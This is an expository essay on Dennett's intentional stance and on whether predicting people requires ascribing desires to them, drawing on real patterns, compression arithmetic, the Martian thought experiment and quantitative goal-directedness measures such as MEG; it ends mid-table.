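# The intentional stance argument that predicting people requires ascribing desires to them

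## The argument and the terms it uses

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and gave it its best-known statement in *True Believers* (1981). He held that people use this method on one another all the time, that it nearly always works, and that for most practical purposes nobody has a better one. His view leads easily to the stronger claim that anything that predicts people well must treat them as wanting things. That claim leaves open how much a predictor must know about what they want. It might be enough to know that someone wants a drink this evening, or a good predictor might also need to know what she has wanted for years and which of her desires she stands by after thinking them over.

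Here, a predictor is any person, program or imagined being that forecasts what people will do. To ascribe a desire to someone is to treat her as having it in order to predict or explain what she does. The word "intentional" comes from "intentionality" and has little to do with doing things on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain intentionality as aboutness: a belief can be about icebergs, which are not themselves about anything. Desires also have intentionality, because anyone who wants must want something, even if it doesn't exist (their example is a two-ton diamond).

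### Three stances

Dennett sets the intentional stance beside two other ways of predicting things.

To take the physical stance is to predict what a thing will do from what it consists of, what is acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook takes this stance when she works out what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. The method applies in principle to everything, including people, but in practice it soon requires more measurement and calculation than anyone can manage.

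Most people take the design stance toward an alarm clock, which means they assume it works as its designers intended. Someone who sets the alarm for seven expects it to ring at seven, without knowing or caring whether a spring or a battery drives it. This works only for behavior that the design provides for. Predicting what the clock will do when full of liquid helium requires physics.

People can use the intentional stance when predicting a system from its design is also impractical. Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess-playing computer. He thought the best ones were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent can still ask what the most rational move would be, given the position and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it. The opponent is then treating the computer as wanting to win and knowing where the pieces are. The same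 person can take the design stance when rewriting the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware, without inconsistency. Dennett considers the choice pragmatic, because a player can always refuse to treat the computer as an agent but will then lose games to it.

### Working out a prediction

*True Believers* describes a four-step procedure for predicting what a person will do. The predictor first decides to treat her as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs she ought to have, given her place in the world and her purpose. The third step is to work out what desires she ought to have, on the same basis. Finally, the predictor concludes that she will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

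In the 1971 paper, "rational" means doing what is best given some goals, some constraints and the available information, whether or not those goals are good. The predictor starts by assuming that the person is perfectly rational and revises this assumption downward if their behaviour shows otherwise.

The rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a person all the truths that bear on her interests and that her experience has put within her reach. A man who watched someone load a gun, for example, will not easily persuade anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. The rule is limited to her interests because people often don't know facts they don't care about. Dennett does not typically know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in the room he is sitting in, though he could easily find out. So the rule for beliefs already depends on some view of what the person wants. Ascribing a false belief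 also requires an explanation of how she came to hold it, such as a lie from someone she had reason to trust.

One of his examples shows how ordinary all this is. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and an eavesdropper hears her side of the call. Somebody she addresses as "dear" is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. Dennett gives the eavesdropper's prediction but skips the working, which presumably runs something like this:

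- **Rationality.** The caller will take sensible steps towards what he wants.
- **Beliefs.** He has just had the conversation, so he believes that Mrs Gardner expects him and a guest within the hour and that she would like some wine. He lives there, so he knows the way home and probably where to buy a bottle.
- **Desires.** He wants to get home, to give his boss a decent dinner, to do what Mrs Gardner asked, and to arrive in one piece.
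- **Act.** He will stop at a shop, get back into the car and drive home.

The eavesdropper predicts that within the hour a car will pull up on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. Dennett calls this prediction a bit risky but a good bet. The eavesdropper makes it without knowing the route, or that the driver will have to slow down at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision.

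Suppose the car arrives and there is no bottle. The 1971 paper describes how people usually respond when a prediction fails. They first revise their view of what the person knew (he didn't hear the request) or how much weight he gave to his various goals (he cared more about being on time). They doubt his rationality only after that. If someone repeatedly proves unpredictable, they may give up the intentional stance and rely on whatever patterns of response they have noticed in him.

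Even when the intentional stance works, it rarely narrows the prediction to one act. In a typical chess position, very many moves are legal and perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Similarly, the stance may justify great confidence that a politician will side with the unions against his party in a speech, but it will not predict his exact words.

### Which desires to ascribe

As with beliefs, the basic rule is to ascribe the desires the person ought to have. According to Dennett, these are, on a first pass, survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. A chain of "why?" questions normally stops at one of these desires. If a woman is running for the bus because she wants to get to work, and she wants to get to work because she needs the money to eat, nobody then asks why she wants to eat.

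Two further rules extend the list. We ascribe to a person desires for the things she believes are good for her, and for the things she believes are the best means to whatever else she wants. Ascribing a bizarre or self-destructive desire requires a special explanation, much as ascribing a false belief does.

A predictor can't ascribe a desire as specific as one for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and butter and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy until the customer orders it. Dennett argues that language lets us ascribe far more desires, and he doubts that a creature without it could come to have such a specific one. He regards a person's freely given word as the best evidence of what she wants, but he thinks that putting a desire into words can also distort it. People often have to ask for something more exact than they had in mind, like the diner who orders baked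 beans and is asked how many. Having named something exact, a person who keeps his word then acquires an interest in getting exactly that.

These rules rely heavily on the word "ought", but Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, points out that logic, decision theory and evolutionary biology do not, separately or together, specify which desires a given creature ought to have. In practice Dennett derives most of these desires from biology. Stich quotes another version of the rules, also from 1981, in which desires follow from biological needs. On this version, naturally evolved creatures want to survive and procreate, and hence want food, security, health, sex, wealth, power and influence, plus whatever local arrangements seem to them to further these ends.

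Neither list contains a moral or personal ideal, such as honesty, loyalty or the wish to be a good father, but the rules don't exclude such things. Someone who says she wants to live honestly gives much the same kind of evidence as someone who orders an omelette. The remark about being a man of your word implicitly includes an ideal, since the diner's new interest depends on his caring about keeping his word. The politician is a more ambiguous case, because he might side with the unions out of conviction or because he needs their votes, and Dennett does not say which desire the predictor is supposed to rely on.

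In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett also discusses second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt claimed that to be a person, one must sometimes want a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. Dennett is sympathetic, and thinks that having such a want takes genuine self-consciousness.

But the same essay also contains a rule of economy, which is to ascribe the simplest, lowest-order beliefs and desires that will account for the behaviour. When Fido begs, it is enough to say that he wants his supper and believes begging will get it, without adding that he wants his master to believe something. If the rule applies to people too, then how deep the ascribed desires should go depends on how much behaviour there is to account for. Ten years of someone's life might require much deeper desires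 than an order in a restaurant, but these essays don't show that it does.

### The argument in five lines

With the terms in place, the argument can take a form that goes somewhat beyond anything Dennett wrote:

1. A belief-desire description captures regularities in human behaviour far more compactly than any known alternative.
2. A predictor with limited resources will come to use such a description.
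3. So it will ascribe beliefs and desires.
4. Predicting people well across situations and over time takes their stable desires and reflective values too.
5. So it will ascribe those as well.

A stable desire lasts across situations and over months or years. A reflective value is something a person cares about and endorses when she considers her own desires.

Line 1 is close to Dennett's own view. The word "known" in it matters because he allowed in 1981 that there may someday be other strategies, and described the intentional one as "the only one we all know now". Dennett and Haugeland add some support by arguing that the behaviourist and physiological theories of their day had failed to match the predictive power of talk about beliefs and desires. The most powerful of these theories also reintroduced mental vocabulary, for instance by defining the stimulus as the "perceived" stimulus. This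 judgement was about the rival theories available in 1987, so it could go out of date.

Line 2 is a forecast about what predictors will do, and Dennett's case does not quite establish it. He argues that people do use the stance and benefit from it, but a predictor could still overlook a beneficial method. Even if the stance would give the simplest description, concluding that the predictor will come to use it requires some process that pushes the predictor towards simple and accurate descriptions, such as learning or natural selection.

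Whether line 3 follows from line 2 depends on what counts as ascribing a desire. Dennett's standard in 1971 was undemanding. He wrote that it makes no difference to the calculation whether one speaks of the chess computer's beliefs and desires or of its information store and goal specifications. On that view, anyone who uses the description has already ascribed desires. Someone who thinks ascribing a desire takes more than using a goal-like term in a calculation could accept line 2 and reject line 3.

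Line 4 is a new empirical premise, which could be false even if the first three lines were true. A canteen manager probably needs to consider only hunger, habit and the weather to forecast tomorrow's lunches. Because line 5 depends on line 4, it holds only for predictors that predict people well in many situations and over long periods.

The five lines don't imply that the predictor shares the desires it ascribes. Someone who sees a mouse facing a cat at one hole and cheese at another will expect it to go for the cheese, even if she doesn't want any cheese herself. Dennett makes a related point about imaginary creatures on another planet. An observer could ascribe desires to them without supposing that they share any peculiarly human inclination.

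Writers on AI safety took up Dennett's argument because they wanted a way to say when a machine should count as an agent. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) proposes asking how well ascribing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour, instead of asking whether it really is an agent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in a comment that predicting a system's behaviour well in the situations observed so far is not enough by itself to know what it will do in new ones.

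### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that predicting people requires ascribing desires to them is ambiguous, and a good objection to one reading may not count against the others.

Dennett rejects the claim that people can be predicted in no other way. He thinks the physical stance would always work in principle, and in *Conditions of Personhood* he says that if some version of mechanistic physicalism is true, as he believes, then "we will never need absolutely to ascribe any Intentions to anything" ("Intentions" is his term there for beliefs, desires and the like). He makes an exception, or nearly does, for a being that wants to learn what its fellows know. It has to treat them, and itself, as having beliefs and desires, whatever other stance it also takes. But this exception concerns communicating with people, and a predictor might only watch them. So the fact that brains obey the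 laws of physics is no objection to Dennett.

**No other method takes as little effort.** Dennett says repeatedly that the intentional strategy is often the only practical way to predict people, animals and computers. He asks his readers to imagine the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like it has ever happened, yet dozens of consequences are easy to predict. The President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve the Secretary of his duties pending investigations, there would be a news conference, journalists would write it up, and readers would send letters to the editor. Dennett can imagine no practical extension of physics or biology that would predict these events. The claim is always relative to the predictor's resources and alternatives, and an equally accurate new method that took less effort would refute it.

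Dennett argues that some generalisations about people can be captured only by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In his example, a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The effect on the market would have been just about the same if he had dialled with different finger movements or spoken in a different voice, or if someone else had placed the order. Dennett imagines Martians who compute all these movements from physics. He argues that they would predict each case correctly but miss what the cases have in common, because the pattern is describable from the intentional stance "and only from that stance". This argument does not depend on how much computation a predictor can do. To refute it, someone would have to find a description that grouped the same cases together without mentioning what anybody believes or wants.

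Line 2 must be read as a claim about how much effort prediction takes. It cannot be read as a claim about generalisations instead, because the Martians miss the pattern completely and still predict just as well.

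## Why ascribing desires makes prediction cheaper

Dennett makes his fullest case for line 1 in *Real Patterns* (1991), a paper about whether beliefs are real. He approaches that question through the easier one of when a pattern is really there in some data and when it only seems to be. His answer depends on how briefly someone could describe the data. This bears on prediction because anyone who can describe a run of data briefly can usually also say something about what comes next.

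### When a pattern is real

Dennett prints six black-and-white pictures, which he calls frames. One program produced them all, and each has ten rows of ninety dots. Along each row the program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gives five black bars. It also adds noise by giving some dots the wrong colour at random. In one frame the bars are almost perfect. Two others have 25% noise, and the bars are still visible. The last has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

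Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend. She can always send what Dennett calls the bit map, which states the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. For the almost perfect frame, she can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the few dots that don't fit. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find it. Data with no shorter description are random, in a sense he takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

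The person sending the frames could try to cheat by agreeing with the recipient to call them A to F and then sending a single letter. Dennett answers that a naming system would have to cover every possible 900-dot frame, so the names would be as long as the bit map. A short description therefore counts only if it belongs to a general scheme that could also describe other data.

Dennett doesn't say how many bits each frame would take, so the figures below were calculated for this report. They treat 25% noise as a 25% chance that any given dot has the wrong colour, and they leave out the bits needed to describe the bar pattern itself. Standard entropy coding uses shorter codes for likelier events, so an event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. The average of these lengths is the Shannon entropy, and no code can do better on average, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy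 to Epiplexity* (2026). At 1% noise, a dot that fits the pattern takes about 0.0145 bits and a dot that breaks it takes about 6.64. A frame with 891 dots that fit and 9 that don't therefore takes about 73 bits. The middle column gives the number of bits needed for Dennett's simpler method, which lists the exceptions and uses ten bits to identify each one.

| Noise | Bits if the sender lists every exception | Bits with entropy coding |
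|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

Listing exceptions no longer shortens the description once noise reaches about 10%. The bars in the frames with 25% noise therefore count as a real pattern only because a more efficient code exists, and even that code saves just 170 bits out of 900. The saving must exceed the number of bits needed to state the pattern, but the sender states it once and can then use it for any number of frames. Belief-desire descriptions have the same advantage. Someone who has learned how beliefs and desires lead to action can apply that knowledge to everyone she meets, adding only the particulars of each case.

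The formula also connects short descriptions with good predictions, because the p in log₂(1/p) is the probability that the sender gave to what actually happened. A better predictor gives it a higher probability and so needs fewer bits. Dennett notes in a footnote that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves in a chess game. If all the legal moves would otherwise be equally likely, and the opponent always plays one of the remaining tenth, this shortens the description by about 3.3 bits a move (again the present author's arithmetic).

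A real pattern can still go unnoticed. Dennett points out that we would struggle to tell one of the noisier frames, rewritten as hexadecimal digits, from a random string, although the bars would still be there. Expert chess players remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but they lose much of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. So line 1 could be true of human behaviour even if a particular predictor never found the pattern.

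### A chess player made of dots

Dennett uses the Game of Life as an intermediate example between the frames and people. The mathematician John Conway invented this game, which needs no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and one rule that determines what every cell does next. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is; if exactly three are on, it is on at the next tick; otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies the rule patiently is using the physical stance with no hidden facts and no uncertainty, and can predict the whole grid without error for as long as she likes.

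Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. An eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. People who know about gliders and eaters can often predict what will happen without working out every cell, although stray debris may make their predictions wrong. They can also use these objects as parts. Dennett reports a proof that one could in principle build a universal computer from them. He also reports the writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-copying machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, which would require a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

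A universal computer can run any program, so this one can play chess, and Dennett imagines it playing against itself. An observer who wants to know what it will do next could apply the rule to every cell for, he supposes, a few hundred thousand ticks. She could avoid much of that work by treating it as a computer and following its program. Or she could read off the position on the board, work out White's best move, and translate that move back into a stream of gliders. A decent chess player could work out the move in her head.

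Dennett calls the saving "stupendous" and says it is at least as large when we predict real people. If you throw a brick at a man, you can expect him to duck. To predict this from physics, you would have to trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his optic nerve to his muscles, which Dennett thinks will always be intractable.

In the chess case, however, ascribing desires makes prediction easier only once the observer suspects that the vast pattern of lit cells is a chess computer and has worked out which cells stand for which pieces. Dennett admits that somebody with no inkling of this would learn almost nothing from looking at it. A shortcut also doesn't always exist. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), one cannot in general tell from a starting configuration in Life whether some large-scale property will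 appear, except by running it.

The example also shows the difference between a short description and a prediction that takes little work, which line 1 tends to obscure. Conway's rule takes a few lines to write down. Together with the starting position, it gives the state of every cell at every later tick, and a shorter exact description of all those states would be very hard to find. The chess description needs the rules of chess, some idea of what makes a move good, and a key for reading the board off the cells, and it leaves out most of what the cells do. It is compact only as a description of the game. It is useful to a predictor mainly because it takes so little work to use. Line 2 depends on this difference in work, because a predictor with limited resources may well be able to store a short rule but not have time to run it.

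### The Martians

In the early 1980s Dennett was already answering an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick about beings who could predict people from physics alone. These beings, from Mars, are so intelligent that we are to them what a thermostat is to an engineer. They see swarms of particles where we see brokers making bids, and they can calculate days in advance what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. They don't need the intentional stance or even the design stance. If having beliefs and desires means being predictable from the intentional stance, we seem to have them for one another but not for the Martians. But Dennett wants to say that it is an objective fact that we have them.

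Dennett first replies with the example of an order for 500 General Motors shares. The Martians miss what the many ways of placing the order have in common. Dennett compares them to somebody who knows all about one spark plug but doesn't realise that different devices would fit the same socket. He adds that at some points in social life, what people do next depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, regardless of their other similarities or differences.

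*Real Patterns* gives a more everyday example. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. An observer would predict the size of the crowd better by asking what passers-by take the sign to mean than by studying its colour or lettering.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) thinks this reply contains a condition that Dennett should have made official. Chemical explanations of behaviour go wider and deeper than explanations by belief and desire, so we need a reason not to always prefer them. Bennett's reason is that belief and desire group together episodes that chemistry would leave separate. He prefers this to the reason that we often don't know the chemistry, which better chemistry would remove. His "unity condition" allows us to use intentional concepts only when they group episodes in this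 way.

Bennett illustrates this with an animal in water. Suppose that whenever it detects a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. That sentence covers all the facts, so we have no reason to say that the animal wants food. Now suppose an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The only thing common to the situations in which it acts is that it can do something in them to get food, and its movements share only a tendency to get it food. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, and Bennett thinks this entitles us to say that the animal wants it. We can then predict, for example, that "it will go after that rabbit somehow". To allow for mistakes, he also counts situations that merely resemble the ones in which food is available, so the animal may snap at something that only looks like prey.

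The condition also helps to decide which desire to ascribe. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want the others to climb a tree, or it might want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. Bennett would look at a range of calls. If all of them tended to make the others behave in whatever way suits the presence of a leopard, but some did not tend to send them up a tree, he would ascribe the desire that the others believe there is a leopard.

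The thrown brick is a weak example by Bennett's test. A man lowers his head when something flies at it, which is one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, much like the chemical and the tentacles. The rule "people duck when things fly at them" predicts this just as well as any account of what he wants. To show that he wants not to get hurt, we would need other episodes, such as wearing a helmet on building sites, holding the rail on icy steps and refusing to get into a car with a drunk driver. These have little in common except that each helps keep him safe. Dennett's comparison with photons and neurotransmitters shows that ascribing the desire takes less work than doing the physics, but for the brick a rule of thumb takes even less. The General Motors order is the better example, because it is hard to say what all the ways of placing it have in common without saying what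 the broker is trying to do.

### The contest over the telephone call

Dennett's other reply is a predicting contest between an Earthling who overhears a telephone call in Mrs Gardner's kitchen and a Martian who observes the same call. Both predict the car, the two people and the bottle, but the Martian has to calculate an enormous number of interactions to do so, including the braking at the intersection. He can't see how the Earthling did it, or how she could know, for example, that the person who got out to buy the bottle would get back into the car.

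Dennett points out a flaw in his story. The Martian is competing against the Earthling, so he must already be treating her as someone who has opinions and wants to win, and it is odd that he doesn't see Mr Gardner in the same way. Dennett suggests fixing the story by having the Earthling learn the Martian language and disguise herself as a Martian. He worries, though, that this would obscure the moral that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another.

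Even with the repair, neither reply shows that the Martian predicts worse. He ties in the contest and is well ahead on the stock market, since Dennett concedes that the intentional stance is notoriously bad at predicting exactly what traders will buy and sell. But he lacks a generalisation. He could rerun the afternoon with a different broker or tone of voice and find each time that the market did much the same, but he couldn't say in advance which changes would make no difference. Knowing that would help a limited predictor a lot, because it could ignore those changes, but the Martian doesn't need to ignore them.

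The Martian's puzzlement may have nothing to do with minds. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, note that Dennett seems to let his Martian reason only by calculating forward from the present state of things. They imagine an Earthling who glances at a rock rolling down a rugged slope, sees nothing for it to get stuck on, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only follow the rock bump by bump will find this prediction as miraculous as the one about the wine, yet nobody thinks that the rock wants to reach the bottom. The contest shows that there are patterns at a coarser scale than particles, but not that they must be patterns of belief and desire.

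McGregor and Chrisley also have a positive argument, which supports line 2 better than the contest does. They imagine a scientist who knows physics but has no notion of minds. She watches a ball roll down a complicated surface and fall through one of two chutes, always within five seconds. A small blob with a known top speed starts from the same place each time, and in over 90% of trials it reaches the spot under the chute the ball falls through within those five seconds. The scientist doesn't know what goes on inside the blob or how it moves during a trial, but she can often work out where the ball will come out. That tells her where the blob will probably finish, and from its top speed she can work out where it must be on the way. Using suitable figures for the reliability of the ball and the blob, McGregor and Chrisley calculate that if the ball's release sends it left, there is at least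 a 78% chance that the blob will go left too.

This way of reasoning starts from the outcome and works out the steps that lead to it. On its own, it treats the blob much as the Earthling treats the rock. McGregor and Chrisley then let the scientist learn something about which parts of the surroundings can affect the blob. In unusual trials, her best approach is now to ask what movement would bring about the usual result if the world were in its usual state, even when it isn't. They argue that the usual result serves as a goal and the imagined state of the world as a belief. They claim only that this thought experiment yields something resembling beliefs and goals. Still, it describes how a predictor with no interest in minds could come to use a belief-desire description, simply from knowing more about usual outcomes than about the processes that produce them.

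### Jones, Brown and the price of accuracy

No actual predictor can calculate without limit, as Nozick's Martians can. A predictor that has far more computing power than we do, but still has to choose how to use it, is a harder case for line 2.

Dennett illustrates that sort of choice with two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones has found a simple pattern and accepts that it will often be wrong. Brown has found further regularities in what Jones regards as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but he has to work much harder for each prediction. Brown claims his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich because his easier system lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

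Suppose each bet is for a pound at even odds, and Jones is wrong 25% of the time and Brown 5%. Jones then makes an average of 50p a bet, and Brown makes 90p. Jones earns more than Brown if he can place at least twice as many bets in a day. He loses this advantage if Brown buys a computer fast enough to keep up with him.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, restates Dennett's idea and expresses part of this trade-off as a formula. He adds the length of a model to the length of the corrections it needs, and prefers the model with the lowest total. His example is the string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he ignores the length of the instruction to repeat something and counts one bit for each wrong digit.

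- "01" eight times is 2 bits long and gets ten digits wrong, a total of 12.
- "01101111" twice is 8 bits long and gets two wrong, a total of 10.
- The whole string written out is 16 bits long and gets none wrong, a total of 16.

The middle option scores best on the formula. (He doesn't list the option of repeating "01101110" twice, which gets everything right using only 8 bits.) Jones's pattern is like the first option, short but often wrong, and Brown's is like the second. But the formula leaves out how much computation Brown has to do. Gładziejewski recognises this and says that an agent's goals and limits also determine how much detail it can lose and how much computation a description is worth.

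He instead uses the formula to explain where our everyday picture of the world comes from. According to predictive processing, the theory of the brain he favours, the brain keeps adjusting an internal model to reduce its errors without making the model needlessly complicated. This would supply a process that line 2 requires, one that pushes a predictor towards compact and accurate descriptions. He acknowledges that some researchers treat the theory as a useful mathematical tool and not as a description of what brains literally do. Dennett suggests more broadly that evolution and culture have made most of these trade-offs for us, and differently for different creatures. In an example he borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird tracks individual insects while an anteater averages over an area that has ants in it.

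### What more computing power would change

In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett says that predictions from the physical stance are more accurate than those from the design stance, which are more accurate than those from the intentional stance, but that the more accurate methods are less portable and require a "usually unbearable" amount of computation. How much is bearable depends on who has to do the computing, and what was unbearable in 1991 may not be now. On Dennett's figures, working out one move of the chess computer in Life means updating ten trillion cells a few hundred thousand times, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ updates. Finzi and colleagues estimate that training one language model, Llama 3 70B, took 10²⁵ operations. Even at ten operations per update, that would be enough for about 300,000 chess moves. This is the present author's arithmetic, and a computer made of gliders would probably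 need many more ticks per move than Dennett allows. But it suggests that a method isn't out of reach just because it takes far more computation than another.

An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows what can happen when a predictor crosses that line. They trained neural networks to predict Rule 54, a simple relative of Life, many steps ahead. Some networks had to give the final state directly, while others could work through the steps in between. With little computing power, the networks that answered directly did better, and they seemed to learn more structure as their computing power increased, such as the types of gliders and what happens when they collide. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the amount of learned structure dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the short rule and were running it.

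If people were like Rule 54, a powerful enough predictor would stop using beliefs and desires. But Finzi and colleagues regard their result as unusual, because the networks could learn the exact rule. With natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure, at least when the total isn't extraordinarily high. They don't test this on human behaviour.

Another reason to think that people are not like Rule 54 is that much about them can't be observed. In Life, the whole state of the world is on the grid. To simulate Mr Gardner's drive home, a predictor would need to know the state of his brain and the position and speed of the other car heading for the intersection, and no amount of computing power supplies these measurements. The Martian in the contest knew vastly more than the Earthling and also calculated more. A predictor with the Martian's computing power that had heard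 only Mrs Gardner's side of the call would be in much the same position as the Earthling, and would have the same reasons to ask what Mr Gardner wants.

A simulation of one brain, however good, is also of little use for predicting anyone else. Somebody who knows that people generally want to eat, avoid crashes and keep their promises can start predicting a stranger at once. A predictor with enough computing power to simulate one person for an hour could presumably use that power instead to make less exact predictions about a great many people. However large its resources, it faces Jones's choice as long as it has other uses for them.

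A predictor with more computing power than we have may still go beyond the patterns we use. It could use patterns like Brown's, and some of the regularities in what we call noise may have no name in everyday talk about beliefs and desires. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to describe people so much better than this everyday talk does that we will give it up, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett accepts that lower-level descriptions are bound to explain more in the limit, and he doesn't rule out a better general-purpose scheme, though he seems to doubt that we will find one. His main objection is that a cumbersome scheme may not be worth the trouble, and that objection gets weaker as the predictor gets more powerful.

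A strong predictor could also combine methods. Dennett allows that in the last few hundred milliseconds before someone acts, the details of what is happening inside her could settle a question that the intentional stance leaves open. A predictor with those details might use them to predict the next half-second, and use her beliefs and desires to predict what she will do next week.

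## How to measure what a goal adds to a prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett supposes that the lectern in his lecture room is a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent would keep still, and the lectern does. Dennett admits that if one correct prediction were enough to make something a believer, anything would be a believer.

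Dennett rules the lectern out because ascribing a belief and a desire to it gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. Everyone knew the lectern would stay where it was, and he picked the belief and the desire to fit. This suggests testing any ascribed desire by comparing how well someone can predict with it and without it. Several researchers have made this comparison quantitative, and they differ mainly over what "without it" should mean.

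### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it turns left or right. MEG measures how much better someone can predict the turn by supposing that the mouse wants the cheese.

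A mouse that never made mistakes would turn towards the cheese every time. Real mice do make mistakes, and a predictor who gave mistakes a probability of zero could not account for them. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each average amount of success, they take the policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) that has exactly that much success and is otherwise as random as possible. For a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, this policy turns towards the cheese 80% of the time whether the cheese is on the left or the right. A mouse could also reach 80% by never missing on the left and missing 40% of the time on the right, but wanting cheese gives no reason to expect that difference.

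The score compares the best of these model policies with a blind guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

- $U$ is the reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. (MacDermott and colleagues call it a utility function.)
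- $\pi$ is the mouse's actual policy.
- $\Pi_U$ is the set of model policies for that reward function, covering all levels of competence, and $\pi^{*}$ is any one of them.
- $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the mouse has to go on when it decides (the side the cheese is on), and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options, which is two.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over what the mouse really does, and $\sum_D$ adds up the decisions if there are several.

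With base-2 logarithms, the result is the number of bits that the goal saves. If a mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy does the same, and describing each turn takes an average of 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.72 bits. Treating each turn as a coin flip takes 1 bit, so the goal saves about 0.28 bits per choice. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which make the same quantity 0.19.) A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and a mouse that turns at random scores 0.

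A mouse that always turns left also scores 0, because it finds the cheese half the time and the model policy with that success rate is a coin flip. MEG measures what a particular goal adds to a prediction, which can be nothing even when behaviour is perfectly regular. A mouse that turns away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28, because knowing that a mouse avoids cheese is as useful for predicting it as knowing that it seeks cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative.

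They also tried the score on a simulated agent that had to cross a small windy grid without falling off a cliff. When they widened the target from one square to three, the best possible policy's score fell from about 55 bits to 24, though it rose slightly, to 27, with four squares. They argue that more policies do well when a goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. By the same reasoning, a desire that nearly any conduct would satisfy, such as wanting to be reasonably content, does little to help predict what someone will do, even if they hold it sincerely.

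When a neural network searched for the reward function that best predicted the same policies, the scores stayed between 46 and 51 bits. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so assuming that it wanted those squares predicted its moves better than assuming the broader goal that had produced them.

MEG does not settle the case of the lectern. If the modeller lists staying put as the lectern's only option, the score is log₂ 1, which is 0. If she lists three options (stay, go left, go right) and the lectern stays every time, the score for a desire to stay is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at every step. The formula compares a prediction based on the desire with a uniform guess over the listed options, whereas Dennett's objection was that we could already predict the lectern would stay put without ascribing a desire to it.

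### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the goal a stronger rival. They describe a system in two ways. As a device, it responds directly to its inputs, and the description lists which output follows which input. As an agent, it has a goal, and the observer works out the outputs from that. They average the predictions of many possible devices, do the same for many possible agents, and treat the two kinds as equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

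$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability that the agents, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same for the devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 combinations of these two inputs and four possible moves for each, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ different devices. An agent wanted one of the balloons and took a shortest route to it, with some rate of error. The table gives the length of each description in bits, converted from the natural logarithms in their paper.

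| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
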